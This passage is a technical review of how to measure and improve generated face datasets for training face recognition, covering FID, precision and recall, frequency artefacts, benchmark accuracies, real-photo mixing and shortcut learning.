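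Zhang and colleagues attribute the generated faces' lower pass rate mostly to their greater variety. The FRGC photographers worked under controlled conditions, while StyleGAN2 learned from Flickr pictures with many more head positions. At a pass rate of 58%, about 29,000 of 50,000 generated faces would remain after filtering. Those would suit a passport check, but the filter would have removed many of the turned heads that a training set needs.

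Zhang and colleagues then scored the images with three programs that estimate how useful a face image is for recognition. One gave nearly identical scores to the real and generated faces. Another rated the generated faces somewhat lower, which the researchers expected because it is sensitive to pose. The third combines hand-designed features from an international standards report, and one of those features, blur, differed markedly between the sets. The difference came from the real photographs, because some FRGC subjects were moving when photographed and their blurred images form a separate cluster. Without checking the cause, a developer might have tried to fix the generator.

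They also used a recognition model to compare 5,000 random pairs of different people from each set. The faces in the StyleGAN2 pairs, generated at ψ = 0.75, were slightly more alike than those in the FRGC pairs, and lowering ψ made them more alike still. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the differences between the two sets are minor. That is reasonable for frontal, evenly lit pictures, but their filter had already removed many of the images that might have shown a larger difference.

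### How FID works

FID is the standard way to compare two whole sets of images. A program passes every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, and keeps the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its final decision. It then summarises each set by the mean of those numbers and by their covariance, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The score is:

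FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance for the real photographs, and μ_g and Σ_g are those for the generated faces. The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second term, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, grows when the two sets differ in the size or shape of their spread.

With one number per image instead of 2,048, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the photographs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated faces have mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.8, the score is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

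Most of that 0.05 comes from missing variety, but the total doesn't show this. A set with the right spread and a mean off by 0.22 would also score about 0.05, as would a set with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, which varies too much.

The score can also be small when the generated set is missing many unusual faces. If both sets in the example follow bell curves, about 135 of every 50,000 photographs lie more than three units from zero, compared with about 10 of every 50,000 generated faces, a drop of more than nine-tenths.

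### Different sets with a score of zero

Two quite different sets can even have an FID of exactly zero. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) compares a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to a flat distribution between −√3 and √3. The flat distribution also has mean 0, and its variance is (2√3)²/12 = 1, so both terms of the formula are zero. Yet about 8% of the bell curve lies more than 1.73 from the mean, and none of the flat distribution does. If the bell curve stood for photographs and the flat distribution for generated faces, about one photograph in twelve would have no generated counterpart, but the FID would still be zero.

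FID fully compares two sets of image features only if the features follow bell curves, so the 2026 survey *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* treats it as a convenient but inexact stand-in for a distance between feature distributions. In practice, the features do not follow bell curves. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) plots randomly chosen features from Inception-v3 and three other networks, and none of the plotted features looks like a bell curve.

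FID also depends on the number of images. Vashist and colleagues compared random samples of real ImageNet photographs with the full collection of 1.2 million. A sample of 10,000 scored 4.13, one of 30,000 scored 1.37 and one of 50,000 scored 0.85. Researchers usually compute FID from 50,000 generated images, so a builder with 10,000 faces cannot compare their score with published ones. The experiment also confirms that a sample can match a collection's mean and covariance while covering very little of it, since the sample that scored 4.13 contained less than 1% of the photographs.

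### Hats count for more than eyes

FID also has a weakness specific to faces. ImageNet has no category for a person or a face, so training on it did not require Inception-v3 to learn facial detail. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of StyleGAN2 portraits affect the score most. On average these were areas outside the face, where Inception-v3 detected objects such as bow ties, seat belts and graduation caps.

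They then selected 50,000 of 250,000 StyleGAN2 faces to make FID as low as possible, without changing the generator or any image. The score on FFHQ fell from 5.30 to 1.78, but the selected faces did not look clearly better. (The starting score is higher than the published 2.84 because they trained their own StyleGAN2 at low resolution.) The same distance computed with CLIP features fell only from 2.76 to 2.64. Choosing images for a dataset by their effect on FID may therefore match how often objects such as seat belts appear without making the faces more realistic.

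In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023) measured how individual properties of faces affect the score. They made 1,427 pairs of generated faces that were nearly identical except for one property, such as a hat, skin tone or wrinkles, and varied how often the property appeared in each of two sets. With Inception features, a difference in the number of hats changed the score far more than a difference in wrinkles or frowning. Blurring everyone's eyes barely changed it.

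Every set of features makes the score more sensitive to some differences between faces than to others. When Kabra and Balakrishnan used a network trained to classify race, age and gender, the score became sensitive to hair length, probably because hair length correlates with perceived gender. Features from a face recognition network were most affected by blurring the nose. Kabra and Balakrishnan recommend comparing several feature spaces and choosing at least one that suits the task.

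### Precision and recall

FID is a single score that worsens both when images look wrong and when kinds of face are missing, and a dataset builder needs to tell these faults apart. Precision and recall measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the photographs, and recall is the share of photographs that fall within the range of the generated images.

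The range of real images is hard to define. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) estimate it from the features of 50,000 photographs. They draw a sphere around each photograph's features that reaches its third-nearest neighbour among the photographs, and treat the space inside the spheres as the range. They do the same for 50,000 generated images, then count how many images in each set fall inside the other set's range.

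Suppose, as a simplified case, that each image is a single number and has a sphere around it that reaches its nearest neighbour in the same set. The photographs lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and the generated faces at 2.1, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.3. The generator makes convincing typical faces, so every generated face is inside some photograph's sphere and precision is 100%. It misses less typical faces, so only the photographs at 2 and 3 are inside a generated face's sphere and recall is 40%.

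In this example, the photograph at 9 is unusual. Its nearest neighbour is five units away, so its sphere stretches from 4 to 14, and a generated face at 13 would count as realistic although it resembles no photograph. Precision is therefore least reliable around rare faces, which StyleGAN2 also generates worst.

On FFHQ, precision fell slightly from StyleGAN to StyleGAN2, while FID and recall improved:

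| Generator | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (2018) | 4.40 | 0.721 | 0.399 |
| StyleGAN2 (2019) | 2.84 | 0.689 | 0.492 |

These figures date from before diffusion models became common, and they describe the generator before truncation. About 31% of StyleGAN2's faces fell outside the estimated range of the photographs, slightly more than for its predecessor. Karras and colleagues considered this loss of precision worthwhile for the gain in recall, because truncation can trade recall for precision but not the reverse. They warned that generators with identical FID, precision and recall can differ markedly in image quality. They suspected that the networks used to compute these metrics respond more to texture than to shape, whereas people judge mainly by shape.

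Kabra and Balakrishnan measured precision and recall for StyleGAN2 on FFHQ with Inception features. Truncation at ψ = 0.7 raised precision from 67.4% to 83.3% but lowered recall from 50.2% to 26.5%. It also raised FID from 3.1 to 21.0, so the truncated faces looked better but were, as a set, much further from the photographs.

### What recall misses

Recall reflects whether a kind of face is present, but hardly reflects how common it is. Vashist and colleagues started with 50,000 real ImageNet photographs spread evenly over 1,000 categories, then raised the combined share of 100 categories from 10% to 90%, leaving 10% for the other 900. Recall should have fallen, but it rose slightly, from 0.711 to 0.740. FID was the better warning in this case, rising from 0.76 to 26.64. A face dataset in which one group has shrunk to a tenth of its proper share could likewise keep a high recall, and only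 a direct count of the groups would reveal the problem.

Exact duplicates cause the opposite error. When the 50,000 photographs consisted of five copies each of 10,000 different ones, recall fell to zero, while precision stayed at about 0.756. Every picture's nearest neighbours were its own copies, so every sphere had a radius of zero. This is another reason to remove duplicates before measuring.

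Vashist and colleagues propose measuring distances directly instead of using spheres. They calculate the average distance from each generated image to the nearest photographs, and from each photograph to the nearest generated images. These one-sided scores, which they call Chamfer distance, responded in tests where precision and recall did not. When they added increasing noise to 5,000 photographs, precision stayed at 1.00 while the distance to the originals rose from 31.4 to 35.0. The scores have no natural scale, so a builder needs a second set of photographs for comparison. The method is new, and they tested it mainly on general photographs, not faces.

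### Measuring with face recognition features

For a dataset meant to train face recognition, the most relevant features are those that a recognition model computes, and using them can reverse a ranking of generators. Kabra and Balakrishnan compared StyleGAN2 with LDM, an early diffusion model, on FFHQ by applying the FID formula to several kinds of features. Scores are comparable only within a row.

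| Features | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN2, ψ = 0.7 | LDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 3.1 | 21.0 | 10.0 |
| CLIP | 1.8 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| Face recognition | 17.8 | 61.2 | 6.9 |

StyleGAN2's faces are closer to the photographs on general image features than on the features that distinguish one person from another. Its recall, the share of FFHQ faces the generator covers, was 50.2% on Inception features but only 3.5% on recognition features. Truncation lowered the recognition figure to 0.7%. The diffusion model LDM had significantly higher recall on recognition features, so the low score is not inherent to the measure. Kabra and Balakrishnan suggest that diffusion models capture more identities because, unlike GANs, they do not tend to turn many random codes into similar images.

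Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, applied the same formula to finished datasets, using the recognition network IResNet18. The table gives some of the distances between these datasets and two real test sets, LFW and CPLFW, a version of LFW with more varied head poses.

| Dataset | Source | Distance to LFW | Distance to CPLFW |
|---|---|---|---|
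| CALFW | photographs | 11.1 | 24.0 |
| CFP-FP | photographs | 47.2 | 29.3 |
| AgeDB-30 | photographs | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| CemiFace | diffusion | 32.9 | 26.1 |
| MorphFace | diffusion with a 3D face model | 35.5 | 31.6 |
| Vec2Face | GAN | 53.5 | 68.3 |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | StyleGAN2 | 158.7 | 122.7 |
| SFace2 | StyleGAN2-ADA | 174.8 | 108.4 |
| ControlFace10k | diffusion | 351.5 | 237.6 |

Distances between sets of real photographs provide a baseline for judging the generated faces. Across the five real sets, they range from 11.1 to 73.2. The smallest distances are misleadingly small because LFW, CALFW and CPLFW share many of the same pictures. The largest is between AgeDB-30, which was built around large age differences, and CFP-FP, which was built around profile views. MorphFace is closer to LFW than AgeDB-30 is, so it differs from real photographs no more than real collections differ from one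 another. Syn-Multi-PIE and SFace2 are more than twice as far from LFW as the two most dissimilar real collections are from each other.

Both StyleGAN2 sets are closer to CPLFW than to LFW but still well outside the range for photographs. SFace2's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, not FFHQ, so more suitable training photographs alone did not close the gap.

The table does not show a simple split between GANs and diffusion models. ControlFace10k, made with a diffusion model, is by far the furthest from every real set, while Vec2Face, a GAN, is closer to LFW than AgeDB-30 is. How the makers control identity and variety seems to matter at least as much as the type of generator. These numbers cannot be compared with StyleGAN2's FID of 2.84, because they come from a different network and different reference photographs.

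### Why a low distance is necessary and not sufficient

If two large sets of images followed the same distribution, their means and covariances would match, and the distance computed from them would be close to zero. A large distance therefore shows that the distributions differ, but a small one shows only that the means and covariances are similar. The sets can still differ in their tails, in combinations of attributes, or in how the images are divided among individual people.

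The formula's clearest omission is identity labels. Randomly shuffling all the labels in MorphFace would leave its distance to LFW at 35.5 but make the dataset useless for training face recognition.

The 2026 results fit this reasoning. The four generated sets furthest from the photographs, including Syn-Multi-PIE and SFace2, were all poor substitutes for real test sets. Among the closer sets, distance did not predict quality. CemiFace was closer than MorphFace and Vec2Face to every real set in the comparison, but it was less reliable as a test set. A builder can therefore reject a dataset because its distance is large, but needs other evidence that a closer dataset is good enough to use.

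### Traces in the fine detail

Image generators leave traces in fine detail that these scores were not designed to find. A common way to expose them is to express each image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole picture (low frequencies) to alternation between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). In photographs, the strength of the patterns falls smoothly as they become finer.

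Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, averaged the frequency spectra of 10,000 FFHQ photographs and of 10,000 faces from the first StyleGAN. The generated faces had a grid of spikes across the spectrum and too much strength at the highest frequencies. A linear classifier trained on the frequencies separated the two sets completely, while one trained on the raw pixels reached only 75.8% accuracy.

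Frank and colleagues trace the grid to upsampling, the step in which the generator doubles the resolution and fills in the new pixels. They trained three StyleGANs on photographs of bedrooms, each with a different upsampling method, and the more elaborate methods left weaker patterns. Upsampling may not be the whole explanation. StyleGAN2's upsampling method should not add high frequencies, but *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) still reports a characteristic peak at the highest frequencies of its images. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes one remedy, which is to penalize the generator during training when its spectrum departs from that of photographs. Dataset builders who use the released FFHQ model would have to train it further to apply this remedy.

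The traces differ from one generator to another. In *SlopeGuard*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how steeply the strength falls with frequency and found that the gap between generated images and photographs depends on the generator, so no single threshold works for all of them. Their detector combines this slope with CLIP features and averages 97.5% accuracy over a benchmark of 17 image sources, including StyleGAN2. CNNSpot, an older detector trained for the same comparison, scored 97.6% on images from Progressive GAN but only 61.0% on StyleGAN2. A dataset may therefore contain traces even if a detector doesn't flag it.

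A builder can measure this part of the gap by training a small classifier to separate generated faces from photographs and testing it on images it has not seen. Accuracy near 50% means that this classifier did not detect a difference. High accuracy may reflect something trivial, such as compression in the photographs but not in the generated faces, so both sets should first go through the same cropping, resizing and compression. The same applies to FID, which changes with processing that people cannot see. Shrinking images to the small size that many recognition models use discards the highest frequencies, so the test should use images at the training size. If detectable differences remain, a model trained on a mixture of generated faces and photographs may use them as a shortcut.

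### Looking real and being useful

People are poor at spotting these faces. On whichfaceisreal.com, a website that shows a photograph beside a StyleGAN face, players' accuracy reportedly peaked at about 75%. Results like this don't show that generated faces can replace photographs, though developers sometimes cite them as evidence, because viewers judge one picture at a time and a single picture can't reveal that a dataset lacks variety. A network trained only on 50,000 flawless portraits of 30-year-olds facing the camera would learn nothing about profiles or old age, even if the portraits fooled most viewers.

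*SynFace* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that distinguishes the realism of generated faces from their usefulness as training data. The researchers used DiscoFaceGAN, a GAN with separate controls for identity, pose, expression and lighting, to make 50 images of each of 10,000 invented people and a synthetic version of the LFW test. A recognition model trained on the invented people scored 99.98% on the synthetic test and 88.98% on the real one. A model trained on photographs from CASIA-WebFace scored 98.85% on the synthetic test and 99.18% on the real one.

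The model trained on photographs did almost as well on generated faces as on real ones, so by that measure the generated faces were convincing. The model trained on generated faces did much worse on photographs. Qiu and colleagues partly attributed this to the images of each person being too alike. To add variation, they made three smaller sets with increasing amounts of a second identity blended in, and adjusted the labels to match. Accuracy on photographs rose from 88.75% to 89.47% and then to 90.95%, with the same generator throughout.

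## Training on generated faces and testing on real ones

To find out whether generated faces are useful as training data, researchers train a model on them, test it on photographs, and compare its score with that of a model trained on about the same number of photographs. Testing on other generated faces would overstate the dataset's usefulness, as the 99.98% score in SynFace did. Without the comparison model, a low score could mean either a weak dataset or a hard test. If the training sets differed in size, the effect of size could hide a difference in quality.

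Face recognition researchers usually train a ResNet-50 network on about 500,000 generated images of 10,000 people, to match the size of CASIA-WebFace, and test it on five sets of real photographs. Each set consists of pairs, half of them showing the same person, and the score is the share of pairs that the model judges correctly. LFW is the easiest set. CFP-FP and CPLFW test changes of pose, AgeDB-30 tests age gaps of 30 years, and CALFW tests smaller age gaps.

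### Scores at equal size

Borsukiewicz and colleagues collected the scores that researchers had published for sets of roughly this size. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | LFW | CFP-FP | CPLFW | AgeDB-30 | CALFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (photographs) | 99.50 | 95.36 | 90.07 | 94.87 | 93.68 | 94.70 |
| VariFace (diffusion) | 99.48 | 94.60 | 89.62 | 94.38 | 93.05 | 94.23 |
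| MorphFace (diffusion with a 3D face model) | 99.25 | 94.11 | 88.73 | 91.80 | 92.73 | 93.32 |
| Vec2Face (GAN) | 98.87 | 88.97 | 85.47 | 93.12 | 93.57 | 92.00 |
| Langevin-DisCo (StyleGAN) | 97.07 | 79.56 | 76.73 | 83.38 | 89.05 | 85.16 |
| SFace2 (StyleGAN2-ADA) | 94.62 | 76.24 | 72.18 | 74.37 | 81.57 | 79.80 |
| SFace (StyleGAN2-ADA) | 91.43 | 73.10 | 73.42 | 69.87 | 76.92 | 76.95 |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues report averages of 79.20% for SFace2 and 94.11% for VariFace, but the five scores for each dataset average 79.80% and 94.23%, respectively.

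Models trained on the two StyleGAN2-ADA sets are far less accurate than models trained on photographs. A model trained on SFace2 misjudges about 20% of pairs, compared with 5% for one trained on photographs. On LFW it scores 94.6% rather than 99.5%, which means about 320 mistakes in 6,000 pairs instead of 30. The gap is about 20 points on CFP-FP and AgeDB-30, where the model has to recognise someone in profile or 30 years later.

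The scores come from studies with different training recipes, so small differences between rows mean little. IDnet, for example, averages 79.1% in this collection but 71.5% in the comparison table in *SteerFace*. A 7.6-point difference could reorder the middle of the ranking but could not close the 15-point gap between SFace2 and photographs.

Generating more images of the same people does little to improve accuracy. SFace's average rose only from 76.95% to 77.71% when the number of images grew from 423,000 to 634,000, and IDnet scored best with only about 200,000 images. Adding more people works better. Langevin-DisCo, which moves StyleGAN's latent codes around as if they were soft particles, reached 90.31% with 50,000 invented people and 3.25 million images. That is still below the result for CASIA-WebFace, although Langevin-DisCo has more than six times as many images.

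### Scores without a size limit

Several generated sets now outperform CASIA-WebFace by being larger. VariFace's 95.67% came from six million images, about twelve times as many as in CASIA-WebFace. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* reports that its two largest sets, VFace100K and VFace300K, also beat CASIA-WebFace on average accuracy. However, models trained on such sets fail to tell twins apart. The makers of these sets treat two images as the same person when a recognition model scores them as similar, so training on them may never teach a network to separate people who look almost identical.

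CASIA-WebFace is also small for a dataset of real photographs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared larger sets only on LFW, CFP-FP and AgeDB-30. A model trained on 5.8 million photographs from MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, averaged 98.66% accuracy, and one trained on VariFace's six million generated images averaged 97.22%. The two sets are nearly the same size, but the model trained on generated images made about twice as many errors. A model trained on Glint360K, which has 17 million photographs, averaged 99.14%.

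Accuracy on balanced pairs is also a lenient measure, because a working system may have to keep false matches to one in 10,000, and its pictures may be small or blurred. In *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition*, Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues (2025) added three harder collections to the usual five, including TinyFace, a set of low-resolution faces. They also measured how many true matches each model accepted at that false-match rate. They found substantial progress in GAN, diffusion and 3D methods, but concluded that a gap to real data remains.

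The newest result in this comparison is *SteerFace*, from May 2026. With 500,000 images it averages 93.72%, the best of the 19 generated sets in its table, while CASIA-WebFace averages 94.78% in the same test. With 1.2 million images, *SteerFace* reaches 94.37%.

### What the newer methods changed

Most newer methods give the generator an identity embedding, which a recognition model has computed from a face, instead of a class label like SFace's. During training, the generator rebuilds a photograph from random noise, guided by the embedding of the person in it. To create a new person, the builder supplies an embedding that belongs to nobody. Because each embedding specifies a person, builders can check in advance that the new identities are far enough apart. *Arc2Face* (2024), for example, sampled new embeddings from a statistical summary of WebFace42M, a collection of 42 million scraped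 photographs, and kept only those with a similarity below 0.3 to one another.

The methods then differ mainly in how they add variety among the images of one person:

- MorphFace guides the generator with renderings of a 3D face model, which set the pose, lighting and expression.
- CemiFace aims for images at a chosen, fairly low similarity to the person's central embedding, so that they are hard but not impossible to match.
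- UIFace combines generation with the identity embedding, which keeps the person recognisable, and generation without it, which gives more variety.

*SteerFace* addresses the incidental visual cues that such generators learn as part of a person's identity. These cues come from the embeddings, which record some of the photograph's lighting, colour and expression, and they skew whole datasets. DCFace, an earlier diffusion set, has too many smiling faces, and UIFace and MorphFace have unrealistic colour tones.

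The remedy is to make the extra cues unreliable during training. Each time the training program uses a photograph's embedding c, it picks a random direction c⊥ at right angles to c and turns the embedding towards it by a random angle θ:

ĉ = cos θ · c + sin θ · c⊥

The component along c still identifies the same person, while the rest changes each time the image is used in training, so relying on the rest doesn't help the generator. Drawing θ uniformly between 0 and 90 degrees raised average accuracy from 91.84% to 93.21%, and using a small network to choose the angle for each image raised it to 93.72%. One setting that favoured large angles made images of the same person too dissimilar to train a recognition model effectively.

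The same work shows how much the generator's training photographs matter. When the researchers trained their diffusion generator on 52,000 FFHQ photographs instead of CASIA-WebFace, average accuracy without the remedy fell about ten points, to 82.16%. The remedy raised it to 84.54%. These scores are close to Langevin-DisCo's, so a builder who starts from FFHQ does not solve the problem just by switching from StyleGAN2 to a diffusion model. FFHQ is much smaller than CASIA-WebFace and less varied, and the experiment does not show which difference matters more.

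### Why generated images teach less than the photographs behind them

SFace2 and *SteerFace* both use generators trained on CASIA-WebFace, but a model trained directly on those photographs scores higher than one trained on either synthetic set. A generator can recombine what it learned, but it cannot add information about faces that its training did not supply, and it loses some of the information that its training did supply.

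*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) examines the loss of accuracy in general image classifiers trained on generated images. The researchers added increasing amounts of a generator's artefacts to real images. Any amount made classifiers less accurate at telling aircraft models apart, but accuracy on the broad categories of ImageNet hardly fell until the artefacts were strong. Even badly damaged real images of aircraft trained better classifiers than fully generated ones, so artefacts were only part of the problem. The generated images also differed in content, and details such as the arrangement of the engines were less reliable than in real images. Telling two people apart is more like telling two aircraft apart than telling a dog from a boat, so small errors probably matter in face recognition too.

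Qiu and colleagues attributed SynFace's weaker performance on photographs to the lack of variation already described and to the rest of the domain gap, such as the absence of realistic blur and lighting.

Their experiments support the point about variation. They kept the number of invented people at 10,000 and changed the number of images of each, with these results on LFW:

| Images per person | Ordinary training images | With identity mixup |
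|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.85% | 80.30% |
| 5 | 88.22% | 88.32% |
| 10 | 89.48% | 90.28% |
| 20 | 89.90% | 90.87% |
| 30 | 89.73% | 91.17% |
| 50 | 88.98% | 91.97% |

Without identity mixup, accuracy stops rising at about 20 images per person and then falls slightly, as one would expect if the later images are near-copies of the earlier ones. Identity mixup, the blending method mentioned earlier, combines two people's identities. If α₁ and α₂ are the numbers that control those identities, the generator makes a face from φα₁ + (1 − φ)α₂, and the label is the same blend of the two identity labels. A face that is 80% one person and 20% another is therefore labeled 80% and 20%. With these blends in the training set, extra images continue to improve accuracy.

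Qiu and colleagues found that varying only the pose or only the lighting in the generated faces improved accuracy compared with a set in which nothing varied. Varying only the expression lowered accuracy slightly, from 74.55% to 73.72%, because DiscoFaceGAN mostly produced smiles. Anyone who uses a generator to vary expressions should therefore check that the images show a range of them.

The number of people mattered more than the number of images of each person. With 50,000 images in total, 10,000 people with five images each gave 88.22%, while 1,000 people with 50 images each gave 83.85%. But doubling the number of people from 5,000 to 10,000, at 50 images each, added only 0.23 points. A likely reason, cited by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, is that generators based on DiscoFaceGAN cannot produce more than about 500 distinct people. If so, many of the 10,000 supposedly different people looked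 alike, and the resulting false labels are a third explanation that the 2021 study did not test.

### Remedies that use no extra photographs

Developers can narrow the gap without new photographs by deliberately degrading the generated images. In *DigiFace-1M*, Bae, Hewitt and colleagues (2022) did this with 3D-rendered faces, which are even cleaner than StyleGAN2's. During training, they randomly added blur, noise and compression, changed the colours, and stretched or tilted the image. Average accuracy over the five benchmarks rose from 71.19% with none of these changes to 82.13% with all of them, compared with 75.83% for the milder changes that researchers normally apply to photographs.

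The gain for StyleGAN2 faces would probably be smaller, because FFHQ photographs already contain some blur and noise that the generator can imitate. The method cannot correct wrong identity labels, but it adds no privacy risk and takes little effort, so it makes sense to try it before adding real photographs.

Bae and colleagues also compared their rendered faces with SynFace's, using the same network and 500,000 images from each. Training on the rendered set gave an average accuracy of 83.45%, compared with 74.75% for the GAN set. They argue that a GAN may change the person when it changes the pose, and that DiscoFaceGAN cannot vary accessories such as hats. A renderer keeps the same head in every picture of a person, but theirs could not show someone at different ages.

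### Adding real photographs

Adding a few real photographs helps much more. Qiu and colleagues used a method they call domain mixup, which blends a generated image X_S with a real photograph X_R pixel by pixel. The result is ψX_S + (1 − ψ)X_R, where ψ is a random number between 0 and 1. They blended the labels in the same proportion. The table shows accuracy on LFW.

| Photographs from CASIA-WebFace | Photographs alone | With 500,000 generated faces |
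|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 91.97% |
| 1,000 people, 10 each | 87.50% | 92.28% |
| 1,000 people, 20 each | 92.53% | 95.05% |
| 2,000 people, 10 each | 91.22% | 95.78% |

A model trained on 20,000 photographs of 1,000 people performed slightly better than one trained on half a million generated faces. Training on both worked better than training on either alone, and accuracy reached 97.65% with 20 photographs each of 2,000 people. Every mixed set also used blending, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from blending and how much from adding photographs.

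Bae and colleagues trained a network on generated faces first, then fine-tuned it on photographs, making much smaller adjustments so that it would not forget what it had learned. With 20 photographs each of 200 to 2,000 real people, fine-tuning was more accurate than mixing photographs and generated faces from the start. They suggest that mixing did worse because the 720,000 generated images far outnumbered the photographs. With 500,000 rendered faces and 40,000 photographs, the average accuracy over the five benchmarks rose from 83.45% to 92.04%. With their full set, a larger network and 120,000 photographs, it reached 93.61%.

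The loss of privacy depends on where the photographs come from. A developer could realistically ask 2,000 people for 20 pictures each, and Bae and colleagues propose fine-tuning for that situation. Their own photographs, however, came from CASIA-WebFace, whose makers did not ask the people pictured for consent. Photographs from volunteers may also vary less than scraped ones, particularly in age and lighting, so they could bring a smaller gain than these experiments suggest. In either case the model has learned from identifiable people, and its developer can no longer describe it as trained only on invented faces.

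The benefit of mixing generated faces with photographs also depends on how many photographs the builder has. Conway and colleagues found with StyleGAN2 that a large enough set of photographs works better alone than with generated faces added.

### Copying a model trained on photographs

SFace and SFace2 tried another remedy, called knowledge transfer, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing model trained on photographs. Both models process the same generated face, and training adjusts the new one until its embedding resembles the existing model's. This method suits the SFace dataset particularly well because the training target comes from the existing model and doesn't depend on the weak identity labels.

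Borsukiewicz and colleagues report that training this way on SFace would give higher accuracy than many more recent methods, and that SFace2 came close to CASIA-WebFace. Such a score is weak evidence of SFace2's quality as a dataset, since much of the knowledge about faces comes from the existing model. A builder comparing published accuracies should check which training method produced each one.

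With this remedy, the builder does not need to collect any photographs, but the result still depends on those used to train the existing model, which usually come from a large scraped collection. The remedy does not make anyone in that collection easier for the builder to look up, but their pictures still shaped the result. The builder could avoid this only by using an existing model trained with the consent of the people pictured.

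Whether training data counts as generated or real therefore depends partly on the definition used. The organisers of the Synthetic Data for Face Recognition competition banned real data with identity labels. They allowed images from generators trained on FFHQ but not from generators trained on CASIA-WebFace. This rules out SFace and SFace2, even for a model trained only on their images. Every team used some images from IDiff-Face, a dataset made with a diffusion model. The winning entry used 1.7 million images but scored only slightly higher than the original IDiff-Face model had with 500,000.

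### Shortcut learning

When a training set mixes generated and real images, a network may learn to tell its classes apart by the traces the generator leaves. This problem, called shortcut learning, can arise if one class contains more generated images than another, because a network learns whatever separates its classes most easily.

Suppose a developer wants to train a classifier for glasses and has too few photographs of people wearing them, so they fill the gap with StyleGAN2:

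| | Generated | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| No glasses | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A model that detects only generator traces could label every generated image "glasses" and every photograph "no glasses". It would be right on 9,000 images in each row, or 90% of the set. A test set held back from the same collection would have the same mix, so the model would also score 90% there.

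On real photographs, this model would never detect glasses. If 22% of the people wore them, as Karakas and colleagues estimated for FFHQ, its accuracy would still be 78%, which might look like an ordinary drop from its test accuracy. The developer would discover the problem only by checking the people with glasses separately. In practice, a network would probably learn something about glasses, because the shortcut gets 10% of the images wrong, but it would gain less from learning to recognize them properly.

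The defence is to use the same proportion of real and generated images in every class, so that the generator's traces carry no information about the label. If 30% of the images with glasses are generated, 30% of those without should be too. The developer also needs to crop, resize and compress real and generated images identically.

### When balancing creates the shortcut

An equal mix in every class is not enough when the photographs also have a skew between groups. In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) studied datasets in which the label correlates with something irrelevant, such as smiling with gender. The usual remedy is to generate images for the rare combinations until all of them are equally common. A worked example with 2,000 photographs shows the flaw:

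| | Real | Generated to fill the gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men smiling | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Men not smiling | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Women smiling | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Women not smiling | 900 | 0 | 900 |

After the balancing, half the men and half the women smile, half of the smiling faces are men, and each class has the same share of generated images. But every generated woman smiles, while nine out of ten women in the photographs do not. A model that looks only at gender and generator traces can therefore get all 1,600 generated images and 1,800 of the 2,000 photographs right, or 94% of the total. Before the balancing, a model that looked only at gender would have been right on 90%, so the extra images have made the shortcut more accurate.

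Qraitem and colleagues proved that adding generated images can't entirely remove this kind of bias, no matter how many are added. Gender still predicts smiling among the real photographs, and a model that can tell the photographs from the generated faces can use that correlation.

The ratio of photographs to generated images therefore has to be the same in every combination of class and group. In the example, the builder could keep 100 photographs in each row and add 800 generated images to each, which gives the same total of 3,600 images but discards 1,600 of the 2,000 photographs. Giving the rarer photographs more weight in training would avoid discarding any, but the network would then train on the same few hundred faces very often.

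Qraitem and colleagues propose training in two stages instead, first on a balanced set of generated images and then only on photographs. The network never sees both kinds at once, so it gains nothing by telling them apart. They tested this on CelebA-HQ, with smiling as the target and between 90% and 99.9% of each class from one gender, and measured accuracy for the combination of gender and smile on which the network did worst. That accuracy averaged 58.9% without generated images and 82.3% with two-stage training. It was 69.6% when the generated images in the first stage had the same skew as the photographs, so the balance of the generated set accounts for much of the gain.

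The photographs in the second stage are still skewed, so the network can relearn part of the bias. The researchers gained about three more points by adding standard corrections for group imbalance at that stage. They used Stable Diffusion, with prompts that named the gender and the expression, whereas someone building the balanced set with StyleGAN2 would need reliable attribute labels.

Qraitem and colleagues include the paired edits of Ramaswamy and colleagues among the approaches that still let a model learn the shortcut, because the edits add a balanced generated set to skewed photographs. In a test on animal photographs, this approach reached 48.9% accuracy on the worst-served group, compared with 72.6% for two-stage training.

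The equal-mix rule cannot apply to face recognition with invented people, because each person is a class and an invented person has no real photographs. Every class is then entirely real or entirely generated, so the network could use traces left by the generator to tell real people from invented ones. Two-stage training avoids this, and it also did better than mixing when Bae and colleagues compared the two.

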